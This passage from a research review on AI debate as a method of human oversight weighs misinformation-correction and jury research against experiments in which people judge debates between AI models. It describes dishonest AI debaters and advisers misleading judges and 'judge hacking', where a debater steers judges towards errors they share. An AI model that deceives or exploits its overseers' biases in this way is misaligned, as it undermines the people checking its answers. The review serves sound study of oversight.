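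A dispute about scientific misinformation shows how easy it is to confuse the two measures. In 2023 Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis whose abstract said that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect in their corrected data was *d* = 0.11, which chance could explain. But in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues pointed out that this figure averaged what corrections achieved, counted as positive, with what they failed to achieve, counted as negative.

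In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the diet worked. The same arithmetic applies to the claim that raised belief from 30 to 70.

| Belief after the correction | Removed by the correction | Remaining effect of the claim | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
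| 70 | 0 | 40 | −20 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Simmons separated the two effects in the 2023 data and found that corrections reduced the effect of scientific misinformation by an average of 0.48 and left an average of 0.39. By these figures, corrections remove only a little more than half of the effect.

In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracín (2025) put the average correction effect at 0.39 and say they never meant that corrections have no effect. They defend pooling correction and persistence partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish weak results for whichever of the two effects they study. If so, both separate averages are too high, and pooling them partly cancels the two biases. That is a reason to distrust the separate averages, but the pooled average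 still does not measure whether corrections work.

Teachers face a similar problem when students arrive with mistaken ideas about science. A refutation text states the mistaken idea, says that it is wrong and explains the correct one, while an ordinary text only explains the correct one. *The Effectiveness of Refutation Text in Confronting Scientific Misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 294 effect sizes from 76 studies and found that refutation texts consistently did better. None of the 26 features of the texts, readers and studies examined changed this. An honest debater should therefore identify the false claim and say that it is wrong, as well as explaining the correct one.

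### The search for a backfire effect

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it had. If this backfire effect were common, an honest debater might do better to leave some false claims unanswered.

Later experiments generally did not find a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing polarised topics on which a backfire seemed most likely. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own party. Nyhan has since written that backfire effects are rare and do not explain why political misperceptions last.

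The pooled measure in the science dispute could also be negative without a backfire, although Chan and Albarracín write that a negative value would signal one. In the table above, a correction that lowers belief from 70 to 60 gives a pooled average of −10, but a backfire would mean a final belief above 70.

A related worry is that repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar, and so more believable. Some guides advise stating the fact before the myth. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found across four experiments that such choices of format made little difference. Tone may not matter much either. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites evidence that rude, neutral and friendly corrections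 worked equally well. It advises explaining in detail why the claim is wrong.

Refuting a false claim should therefore usually help the honest debater, though less than the refutation warrants. It may help less still if it covers only part of the claim. *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of corrections to political claims, found an average effect of *d* = 0.29, with weaker effects when the fact-check refuted only part of a claim. This finding fits poorly with Irving and colleagues' rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win.

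### Evidence that jurors are told to ignore

Trial judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard, such as a confession the police obtained illegally. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of this instruction, with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

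Whether people disregard evidence seems to depend on the reason they are given for doing so. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors heard about a secretly recorded confession. They largely disregarded it when the judge excluded it because the recording was barely audible, but it still influenced their verdicts when the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant. The jurors told about the missing warrant apparently wanted to reach the correct verdict and saw no reason to ignore evidence that was probably true. Connor Desai and Reimers cite another 1997 study, in which jurors were less influenced by inadmissible evidence if they had reason to suspect the motives of whoever introduced it.

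Much of this research therefore measures whether jurors follow a rule about evidence rather than whether they let go of a false belief. An illegal recording can be accurate, so a juror who uses it can break the rule without making a mistake about the facts. The inaudible recording is closer to a refuted claim in a debate, and jurors did well at disregarding it. But a neutral judge who gives a reason for an order has more authority than a debater who objects to an opponent's evidence.

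The story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie helps explain when a refutation in court fails. (A different Pennington rearranged the witnesses in a simulated trial.) Pennington and Hastie showed people a filmed murder trial and asked them to talk through their verdicts. The jurors had arranged the evidence into a story with motives, intentions and consequences, filling gaps with guesses, rather than adding it up item by item. They had then chosen the verdict that best fitted the story. People who reached different verdicts told different stories. According to the model, jurors have more confidence in a story that covers more of the evidence, is coherent and has no good alternative.

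In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie gave jurors the same evidence but presented each side's either in the order of the events or witness by witness. Following the order of the events made a side's story easier to build. When only the prosecution's evidence was presented that way, 78% of jurors convicted. When only the defence's was, 31% convicted.

A bare denial removes one event from a story without explaining the rest. If a defendant was supposedly at the victim's house because of a quarrel over money, and the defence shows that there was no debt, jurors still have to explain the visit. They may invent another motive or keep the old one in a vaguer form. If a lawyer says that the victim had invited the defendant to dinner, jurors can explain the visit without the quarrel. The warehouse experiments support the same idea, since offering a second cause weakened the original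 belief, which reporting that the closet was empty had failed to do. In their 2018 meta-analysis, *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy likewise found that corrections appealing to coherence worked better than fact-checks or appeals to source credibility.

The story model should carry over best to debates about why something happened or who did it. A dispute over a proof or a longitude doesn't involve motives, although the judge may still have a gap in their mental picture.

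### Discredited messages that regain influence

A refuted message can become more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland and colleagues first noticed this sleeper effect during the Second World War, when an army film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), which pooled the research, describes the usual case. People read a persuasive message and learn that its source is untrustworthy, which cancels its effect. Weeks later, they still find the arguments convincing but no longer think of the reason to distrust them.

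Because people in the early experiments could still name the source, Hovland proposed that they had stopped associating it with the message rather than forgotten it, so thinking about the topic brought back only the arguments. Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues later suggested that the warning's effect fades faster than the message's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message adds 30 points to a belief and a warning subtracts 30. If after a month the message still adds 20 points and the warning subtracts only 10, the belief has risen by 10 points without any new argument.

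Some reviewers in the 1970s doubted that the sleeper effect existed, because many experiments had failed to find it. Kumkale and Albarracín found that it appears only when both the message and the warning are strong at first. The effect is larger when people are willing and able to think about the message and when the warning comes after it. A debate can meet all of these conditions, since a rebuttal always follows the claim and a conscientious judge thinks about both.

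The sleeper effect should seldom change the verdict on a single debate, because the judge usually decides at once. It could matter if a debate lasted for weeks, or if one person judged many debates on related questions and carried a false claim from one into another. Most of these studies discredit the source of a message but leave its arguments unanswered, so they apply more closely to a debater who exposes the opponent as a liar than to one who shows what is wrong with the opponent's argument.

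*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports an experiment in which simple "accuracy reminders" made the effects of fact-checks last longer. In a long debate, a list of the claims that each side has disproved or withdrawn may help in the same way, though the debaters would probably argue over what belongs on it.

### Two predictions for AI debates

The warehouse fire and the story model both imply that a rebuttal with a rival explanation should move a debate judge more than a bare denial. In the Reno debate, a bare denial would be that a city on the Pacific is not necessarily further west than an inland one. A rival explanation would be that the coast runs south-east, so a city at its southern end can lie east of an inland city further north. The rival explanation lets the judge keep believing, correctly, that Los Angeles is on the ocean while correcting their idea of how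 the coast runs.

Offering an alternative explanation would not always help the honest debater. The students in the warehouse experiments accepted arson because the reports offered it, and a false cause would presumably have replaced the earlier explanation as well as a true one. An honest debater sometimes knows that a claim is false without knowing what is true instead, while a dishonest debater can always invent an explanation. In a dispute about the cause of a rare illness or a software failure, for example, the honest debater may only be able to object to the dishonest debater's complete explanation.

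The firefighter experiments suggest a second prediction, that judges who write down reasons for an early opinion will be harder to correct. Judges' explanations are useful to researchers because they show which arguments worked, and Liu and colleagues analysed explanations from their own judges. Asking for reasons after the verdict can't distort it, but asking between rounds might strengthen whichever side is ahead. If that is the dishonest side, the honest debater's next rebuttal would have to overcome the judge's own argument as well as the opponent's.

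Stating an opinion may entrench it less than explaining it in writing. Many people in the Bonn trial experiments changed their provisional verdicts, which nobody had asked them to explain.

None of the AI debate experiments described so far tested either prediction. The closest is the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which judges who had already answered once were no more accurate after reading the counterarguments. Perseverance could explain this result, but so could weak counterarguments or the judges' access to the story. The corrective conversations of Costello and colleagues show that an AI system can fully undo a belief it has spread, but the participants also learned that the system had misled them.

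Nearly all the experiments on correction are hard to apply to debate because they correct the claim once, from a credible source, and the claim's author never replies. In a debate, the correction comes from an opponent who wants to win, so a judge has some reason to doubt it, and the dishonest debater can use the next turn to repeat the claim or attack the correction. These differences could matter. In *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, Eriksson and Simpson (2013) found that people gave up a discredited scientific finding more readily when its original authors admitted that it was wrong, which a debater trained to win has no reason to do.

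A judge's reluctance to give up a claim also has a benefit, because some rebuttals are false. Suppose that ten claims in a series of debates each add 10 points to the judge's belief in the answer they support, and that each claim keeps 30% of its effect after the judge accepts a rebuttal to it. If eight of the rebuttals are correct, the dishonest side keeps 24 points it doesn't deserve and the honest side keeps 6 points it does, so the judge's reluctance leaves the honest side 18 points worse off overall. If only five were correct, the two effects would cancel out. Making judges quicker to drop a claim therefore helps only if they can tell a sound rebuttal from a false one.

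To measure perseverance in a debate, researchers would need a comparison that the existing experiments lack. Some judges would read a debate in which the honest debater refutes a false claim, and others would read the same debate with both the claim and its refutation removed. Any difference in how strongly the two groups believe the false answer would show how much the claim still influences judges after it has been refuted. The researchers could then compare a bare denial with a rival explanation of equal length, and repeat the test with true claims and false refutations.

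Researchers could test the second prediction with the same transcripts by pausing after the first round. A third of the judges would write reasons for the answer they favour, a third would write reasons for both answers, and the rest would do an unrelated task. Craig Anderson found that people who explained both possibilities before reading any evidence were easier to correct later. If this also holds for debate judges, researchers could keep asking for reasons between rounds, as long as they ask for reasons on both sides.

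## How the judge's prior opinions affect the verdict

A judge can hold a false belief before either debater speaks. In the Reno debate, the judge leans towards the wrong answer, Los Angeles, from the start, so the honest debater has to change the judge's mind to win. How much this matters depends on how people weigh arguments about a question when they already have an opinion on it.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

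In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 students two invented research reports on whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One report compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. The researchers swapped the results for half the students, so each method favoured the death penalty for some students and counted against it for others.

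Students on both sides found the report that agreed with them more convincing and thought its methods were better, a tendency called biased assimilation. As Lord and colleagues had predicted, students on each side also said they ended up holding their original opinion more strongly. If mixed evidence usually polarised people this way, debate would be a poor method for any question on which judges already disagreed.

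Later research supports biased assimilation better than it supports polarisation. The students had estimated their own change in view, and people may report a change that ratings taken before and after would not show. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues ran four further studies for *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993) and found substantial biased assimilation, which correlated with the change people reported. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguish people who go from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who start neutral and become moderate. They count only the move to an extreme as genuine polarisation, and found that it happens infrequently.

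Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments and found no sign that information against people's views strengthened those views. People moved in the direction of the information. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight errors in the published article, but the result still holds. *Confronting core issues* notes that recent experiments of this kind have focused on prominent political issues and viral misinformation. People might defend opinions differently when those opinions matter more to them personally.

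### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Probability theory partly justifies rating a study by whether its result seems right, even though doing so looks like prejudice. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a flawed study.

Suppose that 70% of studies are sound, and that a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, while a flawed one is equally likely to reach either conclusion. A reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. For this reader, the chance that a study finds deterrence and is sound is 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.518, and the chance that it finds deterrence and is flawed is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If a study finds deterrence, the reader should therefore be 78% sure that it is sound (0.518 ÷ (0.518 + 0.15)). If it finds no deterrence, the reader should be 55% sure.

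| | Reader who starts 80% sure of deterrence | Reader who starts 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study finding deterrence is sound | 78% | 55% |
| Chance that the study finding no deterrence is sound | 55% | 78% |
| Belief in deterrence after both studies | 80% | 20% |
| Belief if the reader also discounts the surprising study's result | 87% | 13% |

Both readers rate the studies as the students did, but neither should change their mind, because the two results cancel out. Polarisation appears only in the last row, where the readers count their opinion twice. They use it to mark down the surprising study, give that study's result less weight for that reason, and then add the reduced result to the opinion they started with.

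A debate judge can make a similar mistake. The judge in the Reno debate may already favour Los Angeles because it is on the Pacific. If the dishonest debater then points this out, the judge learns nothing new but may count it as a further reason.

Checking claims also takes effort, and a judge with limited time may sensibly spend it on claims that contradict what they already know. This works well if the judge's opinion rests on good evidence, but a judge relying on a hunch may end up checking the honest debater's claims and accepting the dishonest debater's.

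### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They surveyed 650 Americans about it and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

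Each session concerned one of 121 claims with a known answer, for example that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judge marked the claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then questioned either two debaters or a single adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The debaters and advisers were all copies of GPT-4o and could cite web pages from a collection that included both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges could not check the sources themselves.

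In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% at the start to 70.1% at the end, while in 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. We can calculate from the published percentages how many judges changed their answers in each direction. Judges who began with the wrong answer ended with the right one in 45% of debates (74 of 165) and 46% of consultancies (79 of 173). Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it in 15% of debates (43 of 283) and 31% of consultancies (85 of 275). Almost all of debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy therefore came from judges keeping right answers, and none of it came from judges correcting wrong ones more often.

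Consultancy's results depend heavily on which answer the adviser had to defend.

| What the judge heard | Final accuracy of judges who began right | Final accuracy of judges who began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser arguing for the true answer | 90% | 75% |
| An adviser arguing for the false answer | 49% | 19% |
| A debate | 85% | 45% |

An adviser arguing for the truth corrected far more of judges' wrong answers than a debate did, presumably because nobody defended the mistake. Overall, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing such an adviser and 37% of the time after hearing one who argued for the false answer. At those rates, consultancy would be as accurate as debate if the adviser argued for the truth in about 70% of sessions instead of half.

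Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points against 4.7). But this is because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Judges' general views also predicted little about their accuracy before the debates, which was 64% for mainstream judges and 62% for sceptics. For example, someone who trusts masks may still misjudge a claim about cloth masks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mistaken answers to particular questions than about a mistaken outlook.

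Debate corrected judges' wrong answers less often when they had been more confident in them. It corrected 62% of wrong answers given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence and 33% of those given with high confidence. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges in both conditions were still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

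The way the researchers recruited judges weakens the comparison between consultancy and debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. For the debates, the researchers invited back the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning best, so the debate judges were more careful and had more practice. They were hardly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies. They therefore probably did not know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at judging arguments.

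### Judges who know the AI is usually right

People mostly consult AI systems they expect to be right, and this expectation is itself a prior opinion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each person answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had recorded the AI's answers and chosen the questions so that it was right on three of the four.

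Participants first gave a probability for each of two possible answers to a question. Half of them then read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer, which was close to a one-turn debate with no rebuttals. All participants then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a new probability.

People were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Reading both arguments made them defer less to the AI. Given the average shift in each group, someone who started out 50% confident in the AI's answer would end up 83% confident after the discussion alone, but 74% confident after also reading the arguments.

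Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the answers are treated as independent, the true effect could range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 10, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments did raise accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong. Across both groups, people answered 72 of those 192 correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the discussion, despite its earlier mistake. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

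People who read the arguments were less well calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.376, against 0.329 for those who did not. These figures are not comparable with those from the COVID-19 debates, because researchers scale the score in different ways. The researchers attribute the difference to people who had not read the arguments deferring more confidently to a system that was right three times out of four. Deferring confidently would be a bad policy with a less reliable system.

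In the shorter version, published as *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and say its results reveal little about more elaborate methods, such as debates with several turns. They also re-examine a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI system did better than either people or the system alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. That strategy would stop helping once the AI knew everything they did. But the difference in messages may also have arisen because harder questions led to longer conversations.

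In the main study, researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of things to check, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned $15 for every correct answer.

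The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that the questions that misled GPT-4 also mislead people searching the web. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others, but ten people are too few to show which explanation is right.

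In most debate experiments, judges cannot know which answer the AI would give if asked directly, but outside the laboratory they often could know or guess. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to decide whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the system claims and may be inclined to believe it because it is usually right about other things. As of 2025, the researchers knew of no published experiment in which human judges using debate or a similar method had outperformed people who consulted a modern AI system that chose its own answer.

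### One debate each on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment so that about half the judges would start with a false belief about the general topic. They picked ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements on each. For supersonic flight, judges first said whether people had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the claim that it paid for early research and gave up. Someone who thinks no such aircraft exists will naturally prefer the claim about research.

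Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each had to argue from the general belief that matched its side. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater cited Concorde, and the dishonest one replied that nobody can ban something that does not exist.

The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, two of which added a group discussion. Of the participants, 92 judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, and 80 did the same with a consultancy. Each person judged only one exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group (*p* = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

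The changes in individual answers follow the same pattern as in the COVID-19 experiment.

| Experiment and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

The debate group's 16-point rise is probably larger than the effect of debate itself. The group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, while the other four conditions started between 50% and 52%. A group that starts low by chance tends to score closer to its usual level the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

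Twenty-three judges changed their answer, 19 to the right one and 4 to the wrong one. If judges who started with the wrong answer had been just as likely to switch as those who started with the right one, about 13.5 of the 23 would have moved to the right answer and 9.5 to the wrong one, raising accuracy by 4 points. Random switching would therefore account for about a quarter of the rise in accuracy.

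Two other conditions give a better estimate. In these, 232 people read a debate and gave their own verdict before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.1%. Regression to the mean cannot explain this gain, because they began slightly above chance. With the original 92 people included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A benefit of 8 to 10 points is therefore more plausible than one of 16.

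It is less certain that debate did better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues base that conclusion on separate before-and-after tests for each group, one significant and one not, but that difference can arise by chance. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 24. Including all 324 people who read a debate narrows the interval only to between −2 and 22. The groups differ more clearly in how much their accuracy changed, but that comparison favors debate because the debate group started low. The debate judges also earned more, on average £16.93 an hour against £11.48, which may have made them more careful.

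General beliefs strongly influenced the verdicts. Before the debate, 62% of judges whose general belief was true chose the right specific statement, compared with 20% of those whose general belief was false. After the debate, the figures were 70% and 44%. Debate reduced the gap from 42 percentage points to 26, but most judges who had started with the false general belief still gave the wrong verdict.

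### Confidence and related questions

After a consultancy, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate. After a debate, it rose from 58 to 68, and judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. But in the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, higher confidence did not indicate greater accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had picked cases that mislead people.

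Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could apply what they learned from a debate to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one pair of statements and then chose between a different pair on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question the debaters had discussed.

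The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the difference between the two groups could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% is not reliably better than guessing. A stronger test would compare these judges with people who answered the same questions after a debate on an unrelated topic. Even a clear result would show only an easy kind of transfer, because every question on a topic depends on the same general fact. For example, anyone who learns that Concorde carried passengers can work out both answers.

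### AI judges with assigned opinions

The safety case of Buhl and colleagues relies on simulated human judges, so it matters whether an AI judge can imitate a person with opinions. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges. In debates, these AI judges were right 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the people they were imitating. They matched the human judge's verdict in 66% of cases. Judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the imitation captured little of how individual people decided.

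Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Among judges with the false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges with a false belief from 20% to 44%. The AI judges were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some may have been following instructions rather than weighing arguments. This suggests that a debater trained against such a judge would not learn much about persuading a mistaken person.

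### Comparing the three experiments

| | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, first study | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that argued | GPT-4o | GPT-4 for the written arguments, GPT-3.5 for the discussion | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sessions per person | About 9 debates, after about 7 consultancies | 4 questions | 1 debate or consultancy |
| Measure of prior belief | Survey of COVID-19 views, then true or false with confidence | Probability for each answer | Choice of general statement, then of specific statement with confidence |
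| Accuracy before and after hearing both sides | 63% to 70% | 55% (both groups) to 73% | 41% to 58% |
| How often the single adviser was right | Half the time | Three-quarters of the time | Half the time |

The experiment with the lowest final accuracy had the most recent and capable debaters, but the questions differed too much across experiments for this to be evidence about debater skill. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate to judge, which avoided practice effects and kept the verdicts independent, but also gave nobody a chance to learn how to judge.

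All three teams asked judges for an answer before presenting any arguments, because they had to measure prior belief. Committing to an answer early could have made judges less likely to change it, whether it was right or wrong. None of the experiments included judges who gave only a final verdict for comparison.

If debate mainly protects right answers, its advantage over consultancy should depend on how many judges start out right. At the rates from the COVID-19 experiment, a group that starts at 60% accuracy would reach 69% with debate and 60% with consultancy. A group that starts at 20%, because most of its members share a misconception, would reach 53% with debate and 50% with consultancy. The second group's real figures could well be lower, because a misconception that most people share is probably harder to correct than an ordinary mistake. A dishonest debater's obvious strategy with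 such a group would also be to agree with what its members already believe.

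## Panels of judges and rules for judging

On a panel, the other judges can outvote one who has a mistaken opinion. Courts have used juries for centuries, and researchers have proposed them for AI debates. Courts and psychologists have also tried to make individual judges more accurate, for example by warning them about bias or telling them how to assess evidence.

### Why panel members must make different mistakes

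Suppose three judges each pick the true answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one judge is wrong does not help predict whether the others are. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If the three judges always make the same errors, a majority vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

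By the same arithmetic, a panel does worse than one judge on misleading questions. If three judges are each independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers this further. The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying theorem in 1785.

| Chance that each judge is right | Three judges who share every error | Three independent judges | Nine independent judges |
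|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |

Most sets of questions include some that judges usually get right and some that mislead them. Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One judge averages 60% and a panel of three averages 62.4%, which is half the gain the panel would get if each judge were right 60% of the time on every question. Even if the judges have never met, their errors tend to coincide because a misleading question misleads most of them at once.

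*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this loss. The random variation in a panel's vote is proportional to [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *K*, where *K* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.44, the vote of nine judges is about as steady as that of two independent judges, and even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

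The AI judges in that study judged whether answers were correct, and the best one was right 89.55% of the time. The ten possible panels of three drawn from the top five judges did about the same, scoring between 88.82% and 89.61%, because those judges shared most of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best AI judge did better than the whole panel, because the weaker judges mostly repeated each other's errors. People may differ from one another more than AI models do, but the biases that psychologists study are, by definition, shared by many people.

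### Debate by jury

Errors that judges share are more dangerous when a debater is trained, because it can look for them. In a 2026 talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argued that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer the debate towards them. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. This helps if their errors are largely uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, combining their verdicts can amplify it.

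The paper behind the talk appears to be *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In a recursive debate, like the one about prime numbers, the debaters influence which question the judge finally has to answer. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that the important measure is a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater could steer it to, not on average claims.

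Average accuracy on the mixed set of questions is a poor guide because it depends on the share of misleading questions, which the dishonest debater may be able to raise. If that share rises from half to three-quarters, a single judge's accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and the panel's falls from 62.4% to 48.8%. With these numbers, the panel is more accurate than a single judge only while fewer than two-thirds of the questions are misleading.

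A panel of judges is harder to fool when its members have different blind spots. Suppose the dishonest debater finds a claim that is certain to fool one judge, while two others each have an independent 80% chance of seeing through it. The first judge alone would always give the wrong verdict, but a majority of the three would give the right one whenever both of the others see through the claim, which is 64% of the time. The panel doesn't help if the claim fools all three judges.

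Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a safeguard that does not need judges to differ. One debater defends a claim, and its opponent may replace the human judge's answers to a small share of questions with any answers it likes. The claim stands only if the case for it still holds after these replacements, so a claim that depends on a few human mistakes should fail. But a true claim would also fail if the case for it depended on a few answers that the opponent could replace. The share is also hard to set, because trained debaters can seek out the questions on which judges err. The proposal is theoretical, and Irving reports no test with people.

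### Voting after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues provide the first results from panels of people judging AI debates. After their experiment on unfamiliar science, they sorted 216 of the people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The members of each group had read about the same pair of statements. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence.

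| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (72 panels) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence (72 panels) | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Individual verdicts, discussion with other people (127 judges) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individual verdicts, discussion with two AI models (105 judges) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Under both voting methods, the same panels were 19 points more accurate after a debate than before it. This comparison does not measure the advantage of a panel over one judge. The 216 people's individual accuracy also rose, by 13 points, because 43 of them corrected a wrong answer and only 15 abandoned a right one.

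Majority voting lowers accuracy when individual judges are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time, so it enlarges any improvement that crosses 50%. The 324 debate readers averaged 48.5% accuracy before reading and 58.6% after. If three independent judges with these accuracies voted, the majority would go from being right 47.8% of the time to 62.8%, a gain of 15 points instead of 10. The observed 62.5% is close to the predicted 62.8%, but with only 72 panels the true figure could be between about 51% and 74%.

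Weighting votes by confidence produced the highest accuracy, but it gave only two more correct verdicts than a simple majority, 47 against 45. Weighting could help if confident judges are usually right, as they were in this experiment. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so weighting might have made the verdicts worse.

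The panels also illustrate Voudouris's warning about shared errors. In half of them, most members started with the true general belief about the topic, and these panels were right 83% of the time after the debate. In the other half, most members started with the false belief, and the panels were right 42% of the time. The corresponding figures for individual judges in the main debate condition were 70% and 44%. Voting therefore seems to have helped when most members started with the true belief, but not when correction was most needed.

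### Does discussion remove bias?

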